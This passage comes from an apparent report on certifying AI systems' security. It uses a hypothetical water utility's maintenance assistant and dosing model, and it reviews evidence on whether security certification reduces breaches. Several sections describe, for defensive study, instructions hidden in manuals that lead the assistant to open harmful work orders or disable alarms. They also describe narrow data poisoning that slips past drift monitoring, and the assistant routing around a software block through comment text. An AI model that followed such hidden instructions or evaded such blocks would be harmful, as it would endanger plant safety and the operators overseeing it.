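If two testers fail to break the assistant in five days of adaptive testing, their result doesn't set an upper bound on how often a third tester with a better idea would succeed. Two teams may also get different results, which makes it harder to tell whether a laboratory is lenient. A certification body should therefore use both kinds of test. Testing on a set of new, unpublished documents gives a number that others can reproduce, and adaptive testing gives some idea of how quickly that number would stop being accurate against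 a determined attacker.

### Setting a threshold

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The introduction states that the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain separate limits for face recognition, chlorine dosing and maintenance assistants.

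Requiring a rate of zero would be hard to defend because no finite number of tests can demonstrate it. A single percentage for every product would also be hard to defend, because a much higher rate is acceptable for an assistant that sometimes orders the wrong gasket than for one that can disable an alarm. TS 104 008 requires the provider to justify each threshold by the system's intended use, operating context and risk classification.

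The utility could start that justification from the number of attacks it expects. If it expects 100 hidden instructions a year and the assistant follows 1% of them, at least one harmful work order a year is more likely than not. If the maintenance crew questioned nine out of ten such orders, the chance of a harmful order going through would fall to 0.1% per attempt, or about 10% a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the alarm is off. The utility would also need evidence for the crew's 90% rate, such as results from an exercise in which managers slip false orders into the normal queue.

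The most defensible rule would set requirements according to how serious an action's consequences could be. If an action could endanger people, ordinary software outside the model should block it, and the tester should accept no failures of that block. For less serious actions, the standard could require an adaptive test with a stated budget, and require the upper bound on the success rate for a specified class of attacks to be no more than, say, 1%. That limit would be a matter of judgement, but customers could compare products tested in the same way, and a committee could lower it as defences improved.

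### How long a result stays valid

Test results for the dosing model are valid only until the next monthly retraining. The assistant can change more often and less visibly. For example, an engineer might add a line to its system prompt telling it to act promptly on safety notices in manuals, which would make a fake safety notice much more effective. ETSI EN 304 223 requires threat modelling to cover the risks of a new or changed setting, but it only recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts.

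Woolslayer (2026), policy counsel at the security company HackerOne, goes further in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, presenting retesting after major updates as a requirement, although EN 304 223 uses "should". He recommends retesting for new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to guardrails or policies, and new workflows in which the AI acts by itself. The advice is still sensible, though HackerOne sells such tests and would benefit from it.

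New tools deserve particular attention. If the utility let its assistant send emails, an attacker could use it to leak documents. None of the original 300 tests would have checked for this, so the old result would not cover the risk even if the model and prompt stayed the same.

A supplier's unannounced update is the hardest change to handle. The utility can check its downloaded model for changes by computing the hash, but a customer who uses a hosted model sees only a name. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned interfaces, which let customers stay on a known version while they test the next one. Without a versioned interface, the customer can send the model a fixed set of questions every day and watch for unusual changes in the answers. This may show that the model has changed, but not whether it has become easier to attack.

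Even a frozen system becomes less secure as people publish new attacks. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that end it. A practical scheme would require an automated set of tests after every change, with some new documents each time so that the supplier cannot train on the old ones. It would also require the expensive adaptive test once a year and after any new model or tool. prEN 18282 has a heading for "life cycle triggers", so the eventual standard could specify which changes require which tests.

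### Continuous auditing

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), addresses constant change by replacing occasional audits with automated checks. The provider lists the laws, standards and policies that apply to its system, then translates them into requirements, metrics and thresholds in a file that software can read. The software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The checks run whenever the provider deploys a new model, and otherwise as often as the file specifies. Unusual data, falling performance or a security anomaly can also trigger a check.

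The evidence from development includes training data samples, code, model weights, settings and test results. The evidence from the running system includes logs, inputs and outputs, performance figures, incident reports and records of changes. The utility would have to give auditing software, and perhaps an outside auditor, access to its sensor history and suppliers' documents, and this access would make the auditing system a valuable target for attackers.

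ETSI allows self-assessment, assessment by an outside party, and certification. In all three, the provider defines the metrics and runs the measurements. An outside assessor verifies or accepts the provider's choices and then works from the provider's evidence. With a direct connection to that evidence, a certification body could maintain what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software renews or revokes as new data arrives. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

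This could catch a silent change within days instead of at next year's audit. But as in Gujarat's old pollution audits, the party being audited can still influence the measurements. A provider could choose an easy metric or leave out unfavorable logs. The certification body could reduce this risk by sending its own unannounced test documents and comparing the results with what the provider reports.

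One of ETSI's worked examples is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and must not reveal personal data. Software scans its outputs and logs every week and after each new deployment. The threshold is 0.5%, to allow for the scanner's false alarms, and a measured rate of 0.3% passes. At that rate, an assistant that produced 20,000 summaries and log entries in a month could pass with 60 apparent leaks. The scan measures leaks only in ordinary use, so the provider would have to add an adversarial test to the same cycle to find out how the assistant behaves when someone tries to extract the data.

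ETSI's other example monitors a sales-forecasting model for data drift, a change in the data that makes a model less accurate. It uses the population stability index, which sorts values into ranges and compares the share in each range at training (e) with the current share (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The threshold in the example is 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the system loses its conformity status and the provider plans to retrain it on recent data. Retraining could be a mistake at the water plant, because if the drift came from poisoned records, it would train the model on the attacker's data.

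Drift monitoring might not detect narrow poisoning. Suppose the utility sorted its historical doses into ten ranges with 10% of records in each, and a contractor moved 1% of all records from the highest range to the lowest. The index would be only about 0.002, a hundredth of the threshold. Drift monitoring helps maintain accuracy, but it's a poor substitute for testing whether someone can poison the data.

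TS 104 008 also lets a provider draw on its suppliers' assessments automatically. A company that sells an assistant could query the model developer's current conformity status and include that status in its own. The utility could not do this with a model from an anonymous uploader. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require this kind of auditing but expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

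### Formal proofs for the software around the model

Unlike a test, which only samples a system's behaviour, a formal proof can cover every case within its assumptions. Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write much of a proof, which lowers the cost. A proof might show, for example, that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

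Such proofs would suit certification well because a separate program checks each step, so an auditor does not have to trust the AI that wrote them. The auditor still has to confirm that the proved property is the one that matters, that the proof's assumptions hold at the plant, and that the proof covers the version of the code in use.

At the water plant, a proof could show that the work-order system rejects every request from the assistant that lists equipment in the safety zone. The proof would hold for anything the language model might produce, including its response to an attack nobody has invented yet. It would still hold if the model changed, as long as the work-order software stayed the same. For this one action, a proof would be much stronger evidence than 300 or even 3,000 clean tests.

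A proof about the surrounding software does not show that the model behaves well. To prove that the assistant never follows a malicious instruction, someone would first need to define "malicious instruction" precisely. "Disconnect the sensor before cleaning" may be good advice in one manual and sabotage in another. The assistant could get around even the proved block by opening a permitted work order for a pump and writing in the comments that the crew should switch off the alarm while they are there.

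The dosing model is more promising because it has only a few numerical inputs. Existing methods can prove some properties of small neural networks, for instance that the recommended dose never falls below 2 milligrams per litre when the cloudiness reading is above a certain level. The utility would have to repeat the proof after each retraining, and the proof would not cover a tampered sensor that reports cloudy water as clear.

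## What is known about whether security certification reduces breaches

The claim that certified organisations suffer fewer breaches can mean that the controls in a standard prevent breaches, that certified organisations have more of those controls than others, or that certification led them to adopt the controls. Suppose the water utility had used strong passwords and installed updates promptly for years before it applied for an ISO 27001 certificate. It would probably suffer fewer breaches than a utility that had done neither, but the certificate would not be the cause.

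There is fairly good evidence that basic controls work, but much less that certification leads organisations to adopt them.

### Do security controls prevent incidents?

In 2020 and 2021, Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate surveyed private businesses with more than ten employees. The law required firms to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 selected did. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used the answers to estimate whether security precautions make incidents less likely. They focused particularly on six basic ones: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software its maker still supports, and encryption.

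Simply comparing incident rates between firms with more and fewer precautions is misleading, because firms often buy protection after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it to begin with. Firms with all six precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms of similar size, industry and internet use, but the precautions presumably didn't attract the attacks.

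To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many precautions it takes. In June 2017 the Directorate had issued detailed security instructions to businesses. Of the 993 surveyed firms that knew of the instructions, 384 said they had implemented them in full, and the researchers compared these firms with the other 609.

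After adjustment for the firms' characteristics, those that had implemented the instructions were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. The results imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the precautions account for that whole difference, the effect of adopting all six is:

5.8 / 15.4 ≈ 0.38, or a fall of 38 percentage points

The firms most at risk were large, had high revenues and used e-commerce and cloud services. Their estimated chance of an incident in a year fell from 80% to 42%. A second calculation used all 20 precautions in the survey. For the same kind of firm, having 18 of them instead of 13 lowered the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

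These estimates are imprecise. The p-value is 0.09, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold unless one tests only for an effect in the expected direction. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5.

The method also depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check. Gandal and colleagues do not believe that every firm followed all 140-odd pages of instructions. They treat a "yes" as a sign that the firm is vigilant, and assume that vigilance reduces incidents only through the precautions in the survey. But staff at a vigilant firm may also question an odd invoice or report a strange email sooner, in which case the estimate would overstate the effect of the precautions. On the other hand, some firms may have implemented the instructions because of an attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are, so the researchers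 consider their estimate conservative.

The survey also defines "incident" broadly, as any attack the firm had to handle in the past year, whether or not it succeeded. Of the 993 firms, 46% reported at least one. Only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm, so the researchers could not examine whether precautions reduce harm. The study therefore supports the view that basic controls help, but 38 points is not an estimate of how many breaches they prevent. The study also does not concern certification, since no auditor checked the answers.

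Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations against five groups of controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) summarises two studies of these controls by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In the second, from 2019, the researchers found 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls dealt fully with 69% of these and partly with another 29%. But closing a vulnerability does not always prevent a breach, because an attacker may instead trick an employee into revealing a password.

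### Do certified organisations have more controls?

An organisation applies for Cyber Essentials by completing a self-assessment, which a certification body reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the body also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. A certified organisation should therefore have all five groups of controls, at least when it is assessed. Both certificates last a year.

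Many organisations report having the controls without holding a certificate. In a 2023 government survey cited by Pye Tait Consulting, 61% of large businesses said they followed the controls in all five areas, but only about 31% of all large businesses held a certificate. Roughly half of those that claimed to have the controls were therefore uncertified. Some of them may have been wrong about their own systems, since no assessor had checked them.

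ISO 27001 certificates give less assurance about any particular control, because organisations choose controls according to their own risk assessments. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Still, a customer who assumes that an ISO 27001 holder has all the basic controls in place will sometimes be wrong.

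A Norwegian study examined how ISO 27001 affects the technical security of electricity grid operators. According to a summary by NTNU, a university in Trondheim, the analysis predicts a significant improvement for small operators, an unclear result for medium-sized ones and a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may have had more to fix. The negative effect for large operators is harder to explain and may be due to other differences between the operators.

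### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

British officials most often quote the statistic that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. It appears in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The UK government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, repeats it. In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, said that the government could now prove that the scheme improves security, and gave this figure as the evidence.

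In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W (2024), head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme, identifies the source as the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with certification. A year earlier the NCSC had put the figure at 80%, comparing 2022 claims by certified organisations with those by organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

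None of these announcements gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions any adjustment for the policyholders' size or industry. The change from 80% to 92% is also a reason for caution. It means certified organisations went from making a fifth as many claims as the others to about a twelfth as many, and the controls are unlikely to have improved that much in so short a time. If the insurer received only a few claims from certified organisations, chance could explain much of the change.

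The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, for which the firm surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The evaluation relied mostly on what respondents believed. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. The firm did not try to measure how many attacks succeeded, because attacks may be rare and organisations may not admit to them.

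Confidence was a poor measure of certification's effect. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as certificate holders, which Pye Tait Consulting attributes partly to overconfidence. The firm also did not match the two groups, so their answers could differ for reasons unrelated to certification. Of the certificate holders who answered a question about supply chains, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they started using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

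### How selection could produce the gap

Organisations choose whether to apply for Cyber Essentials, and few do. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the number of certificate holders in February 2024 at just over 31,000, out of more than 5 million eligible organisations. Those that apply may already be more careful than the rest. This selection effect can create a large gap in claims between certified and uncertified organisations even if the certificate changes nothing.

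Suppose careful organisations make 5 claims per 1,000 policies a year and careless ones make 30, whether or not they are certified. These numbers are invented.

| | Careful | Careless | Claims per 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified organisations | 90% | 10% | 7.5 |
| Uncertified organisations | 20% | 80% | 25 |

The certified group makes 70% fewer claims, although certification has prevented none of them.

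The two groups may also differ in how readily they claim. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says the free cover pays at most £25,000 and is for British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole organisation. A company that got the policy free may forget it, or may claim on a larger policy it holds elsewhere. Some of Pye Tait Consulting's interviewees had more extensive cover. A company that pays for a cyber policy may do so because it expects trouble. If certified organisations claimed for only half of their insured incidents, their rate in the example would fall from 7.5 to 3.75 per 1,000, 85% below the uncertified group's rate.

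To get from there to 92%, or 2 claims per 1,000, certification would have to prevent about 47% of the remaining claims, which would still be a large benefit. The real effect would be larger if there were less selection and could be zero if there were more. The 92% figure alone is not enough to tell which is right.

Selection can also hide a benefit. In the Israeli data, the firms with the most precautions reported more incidents because they were more attractive targets. Certified British organisations might likewise face more attacks. They rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified. They may be more concerned because they face greater risks, or only because they know more about those risks.

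Certificate holders mostly thought they would have had the controls without certification. When asked how fully they would have put each group of controls in place, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait Consulting warns that people may overestimate what they would have done, and its interviews support this. One large company discovered through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 computers at the end of their supported life. The lighting manufacturer Marl International found that it already met around 90% of the requirements, but the outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus found faults, which the company then fixed.

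The most common main reason organisations gave for getting their first certificate, cited by 35%, was that government contracts required it. For these organisations, certification is more likely to have caused the improvement, because they might not have made it otherwise. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and, according to IASME, reports about 80% fewer security incidents. The partners' own enthusiasm for security cannot easily explain this, since all of them had to certify. But the company may have made other security changes in the same period, and IASME gives no figures for similar firms without the requirement.

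These cases make it likely that certification causes some improvement, particularly where an assessor tests the systems. The Gujarat pollution experiment also suggests that accurate audits can change what companies do. Nobody can yet say how much of the 92% is due to certification.

### ISO 27001, incidents and reputation

Researchers have studied why organisations adopt ISO 27001 and what investors think of it more than how often certified organisations suffer breaches. Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, surveyed 180 German organisations. Of the 53 that had adopted the standard, 20 had a certificate and 33 did not, so comparing the two groups can help separate the effects of the standard from those of the certificate, at least in the respondents' opinion.

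Certified and uncertified organisations both wanted mainly to comply with the law, raise staff awareness and reduce the risk of breaches. Both also thought they had reduced this risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, the certified organisations rated this benefit at 3.8 and the uncertified ones at 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The certificate seemed to help with customers. Certified organisations rated the improvement in their reputation at 3.4, compared with 2.5 for the others, and the increase in sales at 2.8, compared with 1.8. With so few respondents, the results only suggest that companies pay for the certificate largely for commercial reasons. The most common reason given for not adopting the standard at all was that customers did not ask for it.

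Mirtsch also asked organisations whether they had ever had an incident that affected important information. Adopters had fewer incidents according to the article's text, but in its figures 30% of adopters reported one, compared with 22% of other organisations. This does not mean that ISO 27001 causes breaches, because adopters were more often very large or in the IT industry, some may have adopted the standard because of an incident, and a firm that monitors its systems notices more incidents. A fifth of the adopters did not answer the question, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Among these studies of ISO 27001, only Mirtsch's compares how often adopters and other organisations had incidents, and it has no credible comparison group.

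Several researchers have used share prices instead. In an event study, they use the whole market's movement to estimate how much a company's share price would have changed that day without the news, then subtract this from the actual change to get the "abnormal return". If a company's shares rise by 1% on a day when the market's movement predicts a rise of 0.3%, the abnormal return is 0.7%.

Deane and colleagues examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification by companies in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They found an average abnormal return of 0.72% over the day of the announcement and the day before. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, examined 76 certifications, most of them outside the United States, and found that share prices instead fell significantly relative to expectations. They also studied 145 Cyber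 Essentials certificates held by large companies on the London Stock Exchange and found a positive reaction.

The difference may have little to do with how well either standard works. Many British government departments buy only from suppliers with Cyber Essentials, so the certificate can lead directly to sales. ISO 27001 requires more work, and investors may expect further costs. Malliouris and Simpson also suggest that some investors might take a new certificate as a sign of an undisclosed breach.

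Other studies do not settle the disagreement. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, reviews two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no positive effect on share prices. It also describes research on 143 American listed companies that linked certification to higher profitability and productivity. Özmen and colleagues themselves studied how 97 Finnish technology companies present their security to the public. The 35 with certificates used them in quite different ways on their websites and in annual reports and press releases.

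*The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* tested investors' reactions more directly, in an experiment with 202 participants recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. According to the abstract, participants reacted less negatively to a company that had suffered a data breach if it had an ISO 27001 certificate from an independent certification body. The certificate could lose some of this effect if the certification body was connected to the firm that audited the company's accounts.

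A good record on corporate social responsibility also softened the reaction, and having both brought no additional benefit. Such a record does not protect a database from attackers, so the participants were probably judging the company's character more than its defences.

All these studies of share prices and investors measure reputation rather than security. Investors can see that a company has a certificate, but not how many breaches it prevented. A certificate that prevented no attacks could still raise the share price by bringing in customers, and one that prevented many could lower it if investors thought it cost too much.

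### Certified products and known vulnerabilities

For products, researchers can look up publicly reported flaws instead of asking companies about incidents. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) did this in *sec-certs* for IT products certified under Common Criteria. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match each one with the National Vulnerability Database, an American register of known security flaws. In a sample they checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. The software also collects certificates under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, but the vulnerability analysis covers only Common Criteria.

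The study found known flaws in 362 of the certified products, or about 7%. The real share is probably higher, because the software matched only 13% of the certificates to a product record in the database. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified, and the other 41% before. The common types, such as memory errors and poor input checking, were similar to those in ordinary open-source software.

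Common Criteria certificates have an evaluation assurance level, which indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. If closer examination finds more problems before a product goes on sale, products with a higher level should have fewer flaws afterwards. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings match.

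| | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Level of vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Level of test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products that were evaluated more thoroughly had less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. This is consistent with evaluators catching the worst mistakes and missing many smaller ones, but it does not prove it, because makers choose the level of evaluation and products at high levels may differ in other ways. For instance, they may be simpler, or have fewer users and attract less attention from researchers. The analysis also did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot show whether certified products are safer.

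The researchers left smartcards out of these calculations because the industry rarely reports flaws to the database, but one of the most serious known cases involved smartcards. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain certified chips generated cryptographic keys, which allowed an attacker to work out the private key. Estonia's national identity cards used the affected software. An Austrian health provider had warned EU governments in June, but the warning named other products, and Estonia realised only in September that its cards were affected. Janovsky and colleagues traced two vulnerable chips from that warning and found that more than a hundred other certificates refer to them.

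A certificate can also stay in force while a flaw remains. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to certified products with known flaws. One product was certified with three publicly known flaws, which its maker took another three years to fix. Another maker left in a vulnerable feature that was off by default and changed the manual to make sure it stayed off. Some makers argued that a flaw was in a part of the product the certificate didn't cover.

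These problems could also affect products certified to IEC 62443. The correlation with severity is harder to apply to these products, because a higher security level means a product has more protective functions, not necessarily that assessors examined its code more closely.

### How far this carries over to AI

The water utility's AI systems also need conventional protection, and the Israeli results suggest that such protection helps. With two-factor authentication, an attacker cannot copy the dosing model or rewrite the assistant's instructions using only a stolen administrator password. This supports McKerchar's view that the security fundamentals still matter most, although the survey did not look at attacks on AI.

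The evidence on certification does not extend to controls against attacks on a model's behaviour. None of the six basic precautions would stop an instruction hidden in a pump manual. AI-specific controls are also less certain to work, since tailored attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. Even if certification persuaded every company to install one of those defences, the number of successful attacks might hardly change. The evidence on certification probably applies better to controls that limit what the AI can do, such as restricted permissions, since these resemble ordinary access control.

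Selection will be a problem for AI certificates too. Early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, such as AWS and BCG, have far more security staff than a water utility, but they also run more AI systems and are more attractive targets. Comparing their incidents with those of other companies could therefore make certification look more or less effective than it is.

Attacks on AI may also be missing from the records such a comparison would use. If someone poisoned the dosing model, the operators might treat the low doses as ordinary errors. The utility would then report no incident and make no insurance claim. A database of product flaws would not cover the model either, because the utility built it and nobody else uses it.

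The findings about reputation probably apply most readily to AI certificates, since investors and customers can react to a certificate without knowing what it covers. A company whose AI assistant leaked customers' data might face less criticism if it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Companies would then have a reason to pay for AI certificates even if the certificates prevented no attacks.

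## What evidence would show that AI security standards work

An AI security standard works if organisations that follow it suffer fewer successful attacks on their AI systems than they would have without it. If the water utility certifies its maintenance assistant and has no incident the next year, the standard may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the standard, a study needs a comparison group to estimate it.

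Researchers must also decide what counts as a successful attack before they see any results. Counting the harmful work orders that the assistant opens is probably the best compromise. Counting every hidden instruction it follows would include many that a block in the work-order system would make harmless, while counting only sabotage that the maintenance crew carries out would leave too few cases to study.

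### Four outcome measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Real attacks and their consequences | Attacks nobody notices | Record an attack as an ordinary model error |
| Insurance claims | Losses large enough to claim for | Losses below the deductible or outside the policy | Pay for small losses itself to keep its premium down |
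| Attack success rate in independent tests | Resistance to the attacks the testers try | Other attacks, and how often real attackers try | Train the model on similar attacks, or submit a better-protected version than the one in use |
| Time to fix | Speed of response to a reported flaw | Flaws nobody reports | Close the report without a retest |

The number of incidents is the most direct measure of whether a standard works, but a good standard can raise the recorded number by improving detection. If the utility starts comparing its sensor history with laboratory samples, it may discover poisoning that it would previously have blamed on a faulty sensor.

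*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) dealt with part of this problem by counting only incidents that required a formal response, such as containment. The study followed 15 organisations that made conventional security improvements between August 2024 and August 2025. Incidents fell by 35% on average, even though logging improved. Many of the organisations started out logging less than 40% of what they should, and all of them ended above 80%.

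Time to fix is a poor measure for AI models. A supplier can filter out the exact sentence in a vulnerability report within an hour and still leave the assistant open to the same instruction in other words. A fix should count as complete only when a tester can no longer make any variant of the attack work.

### How many organisations a study needs

Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power at the 5% level. If the standard really has the expected effect, the study then has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the standard has no effect, the study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. When p₁ is the yearly share of organisations that suffer an incident without the standard and p₂ is the share with it, each group needs about this many organisations:

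n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% level and the 80% power. For a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the result is:

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.025² ≈ 900

| Yearly share with an incident | Effect of the standard | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% falls to 2.5% | Halves incidents | 900 |
| 1% falls to 0.5% | Halves incidents | 4,700 |
| 5% falls to 4% | Prevents one in five | 6,700 |

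Nobody knows which row is realistic for attacks on AI, because nobody knows how common successful attacks are.

There are not yet enough certificates for any of these studies. ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest example, although it concerns AI management more than AI security. NovelVista, a training company, cites an estimate of about 350 certified organisations in mid-2026. *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group published on LiveNews.co.nz, put the number below 400 in October. Neither is an official count, but they are close enough to each other to show that even 900 certified organisations would be hard to find.

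Researchers could follow 350 certified organisations and 350 others for longer. If each group's annual incident rate stayed constant, the researchers would need about two and a half years to detect a difference between 5% and 2.5%, and about 13 years to detect one between 1% and 0.5%. By then, the AI systems, the attacks and probably the standard would have changed.

A larger comparison group would help, since uncertified organisations are easy to find. With about 4,800 uncertified organisations, a study would need 350 certified ones to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% in one year. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, it would need at least 1,560 certified organisations, however many uncertified ones it included.

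### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers could compare the change in incidents among organisations that certify early with the change over the same period among those that certify later. Late adopters are a better comparison than organisations that never certify because, like early adopters, they decide that a certificate is worth having.

In an invented example, the yearly share of early adopters with an incident falls from 6% to 4% after they certify. Among the late adopters, who do not yet have a certificate, it falls from 5% to 4.5%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

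(4 − 6) − (4.5 − 5) = −1.5 percentage points

This design needs several years of incident records for both groups, starting before the first certificate and using one definition of an incident throughout. Its main weakness is that organisations choose when to certify. If a company seeks a certificate after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even without the certificate.

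Corona-Fraga and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no comparison group, and they recommend including one in future studies. Their results also show why the groups being compared should start with similar levels of security. Incidents fell by 42% to 51% at the universities and public bodies but by only 4% to 9% at the four financial firms, which were probably better protected already because of obligations such as ISO 27001. A study of early adopters with large security teams might therefore underestimate how much a standard could help a small utility. One way to match organisations is to score their exposure to attack before they certify. Among the 15 organisations, such a score correlated at 0.74 with the number of incidents they had already suffered.

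An AI control in Annex A of ISO 27001 would suit this design unusually well. It would affect nearly 100,000 certificates, and many companies would adopt the new edition at their next renewal audit. The date of that audit depends mostly on when the company first certified, which has little to do with AI, so researchers could compare companies whose renewal falls early in the transition period with those whose renewal falls late. They should group companies by scheduled renewal date, even those that switch sooner, because early switchers may be the most worried about AI.

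A finding that early adopters improved no more than late adopters would count against the standard only if the study was large enough. With 350 organisations in each group, a study would miss a real fall in the incident rate from 5% to 2.5% more than half the time. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a benefit would justify the cost of certification, perhaps a fifth fewer incidents, and conclude that the standard has failed only if the confidence interval excludes a benefit that large.

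### Certification and stricter audits by lottery

A government could offer to pay for AI security certification and choose the recipients by lottery. Because the choice would be random, winners and losers would on average be equally careful and equally attractive to attackers. To compare them, researchers would need the full list of applicants and each applicant's later incidents or test results, including those of winners who never certified.

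The main problem would be that some winners fail to certify while some losers pay for certification themselves. Suppose 60% of winners and 10% of losers end up with a certificate that cuts the risk of an incident from 5% to 2.5%. Then 3.5% of winners and 4.75% of losers would have an incident, and the study would need about 4,000 applicants per group to detect the difference. If winners in a study of that size suffered as many successful attacks as losers, despite holding far more certificates, that would be strong evidence against the standard.

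An easier experiment would randomise how strictly auditors check organisations that already have certificates. It would follow the Gujarat pollution experiment by Duflo and colleagues, in which auditors in the reformed system knew that each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced check.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at all the plants. The survey was essential because the reform changed what auditors reported as well as how much the plants polluted. Relative to the repeat measurements, auditors in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors in the old system did. True pollution fell by about as much, so the reform might have appeared to achieve almost nothing if judged by the auditors' reports alone.

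Certification bodies could randomly select half their clients for an unannounced repeat of part of the audit. A year later, an independent laboratory would attack the AI systems of both halves. The main risk is that auditors might become stricter with all their clients, which would hide some of the effect of the repeat audits. This may not be a serious problem, because auditors in Gujarat who worked under both audit systems still reported differently in each.

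The experiment could help distinguish a badly enforced standard from a badly written one, though it would not show whether certification is better than no certification. If stricter audits made attacks less likely to succeed, the existing audits were too lenient. If clients met every requirement under strict audits and attacks still succeeded as often, the committee would have to change the requirements.

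### Blind attacks on certified and uncertified systems

Researchers can also commission attacks. A coordinator would choose certified and uncertified systems that do similar jobs, get the owners' permission to attack copies of them, and remove anything that identifies the owners. Testers would spend the same time and use the same tools on each copy. They wouldn't know which systems were certified, because they might otherwise try harder against the ones they expected to break.

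Such a study needs far fewer systems than an incident study needs organisations, because successful attacks are much more common in tests. To detect a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 10%, the formula gives:

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.1² ≈ 196 attempts per group

Attempts on the same system tend to have similar results, so testers cannot make all 196 attempts on one assistant. With 30 attempts per system and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need 64 certified and 64 uncertified systems. Making 100 attempts per system would reduce the number of systems only to about 60 per group, so testers should spend their time on more systems rather than more attempts on each.

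Even the few hundred existing certificate holders could supply 64 systems, and testers could finish within months. Researchers studying incidents have to wait for real attacks and for the victims to notice them.

The main threat to validity is that companies choose whether to take part. Those that volunteer an uncertified system are probably more confident in it than most, which would make the standard look less effective than it is. Certified companies might volunteer only their best systems, which would make it look more effective. A certification scheme could prevent the second bias by requiring every certified company to accept testing if chosen at random.

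If the testers broke into certified systems as often as uncertified ones, and the study was precise enough to rule out a useful difference, the standard would have failed to make break-ins harder, which is its most direct purpose. A lower success rate against certified systems would be encouraging but not conclusive, because attackers might compensate by trying more often, or use a stolen password instead. Researchers should therefore follow the tested organisations for several years and check whether those that did poorly in the tests suffer more incidents.

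### Matching insurance claims to certificates

An insurer with thousands of uncertified policyholders could provide the large comparison group that an incident study needs. Researchers would need each policy's dates, limit, deductible and exclusions, the policyholder's size and industry, and all claims, including those the insurer refused. They would match these records to the dates and scope of each certificate, because a claim over a chatbot, for example, should not count against a certificate that covers only a company's fraud detection system.

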